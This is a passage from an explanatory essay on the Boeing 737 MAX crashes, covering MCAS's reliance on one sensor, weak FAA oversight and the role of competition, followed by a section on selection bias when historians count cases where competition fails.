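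The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down as the pilots struggled to raise it. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had raised concerns about relying on a single sensor.

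Airlines could easily compare fuel use, prices, delivery dates and the cost of retraining pilots. Boeing aimed to spare pilots simulator training for the 737 MAX, and it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed it. Drawing attention to MCAS, a powerful new flight-control system, would have put that aim at risk, and Boeing removed references to it from the material it gave pilots. Airlines therefore rewarded Boeing for visible savings without knowing about the danger that came with them.

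The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the design, didn't see the danger clearly either. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and relied on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design needed attention, so strict rules gave little protection. The FAA approved the MAX as a variation on an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, and it made its own detailed analysis of MCAS only after the first crash.

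In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. California, by contrast, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road after one accident with one victim. Investors were no quicker to react than the FAA. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second.

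Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. A draft FAA review from February 2019 found no violations, although it noted some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The committee replied that if an aircraft model could comply and still crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which made its position harder to defend. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

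Boeing reversed its plans within months of Airbus's launch, which is strong evidence that rivalry drove it to put new engines on the 737. The evidence that rivalry led to the fatal faults is weaker. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and some of its account of Boeing's culture comes from employees who had approached the committee with complaints. Airbus, under the same competitive pressure, also put new engines on an old design and had no comparable crashes. Competition can explain why Boeing was in a hurry, but the company could have afforded a second sensor. It spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, about six times what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft.

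The crashes were triggering accidents. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and began recommending simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the employees who check designs on its behalf. But the first crash killed 189 people, and regulators did not ground the aircraft until after the second.

### Why a list of cases can't show how often competition fails

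Disasters are easy for historians to find because they lead to inquiries, court cases and books. Far more people have heard of the 737 MAX than of how memory chips became more reliable in the early 1980s. The many products that improved without a price war or a public embarrassment left even less of a record.

Suppose competition improves safety without a disaster in 80 industries out of 100 and fails in the other 20. Researchers publish one study on each of 18 failures and 8 successes. A reader who collects all 26 studies will find that competition failed in 69% of them, although it failed in 20% of the industries. Reading more studies chosen in the same way won't correct this overestimate.

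The public makes a similar mistake about risk, which Langlois and colleagues call "the bias of the spectacular". They mention that Americans in the 1980s believed flying was becoming more dangerous when it was becoming safer. Steamboats no longer looked like a simple case of an industry out of control once researchers estimated how many miles people had travelled on them.

The historical record can also make competition look better than it is. If an industry takes bad risks and gets lucky, there is no disaster to investigate. When garages test cars badly, the pollution causes illnesses that nobody traces back to the garages. Companies publicise their improvements, and histories often leave out the firms that closed.

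Bennett and colleagues avoided much of this problem within one industry by using every relevant test in the state, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A fair count across industries would need the same approach. Researchers could, for example, list every product on sale in 1950 that had a known danger, then record what happened to each over the next thirty years. The examples of chips, cars, restaurants, steamboats, garages and aircraft were not chosen this way, so they can show how competition succeeds or fails but not how often.
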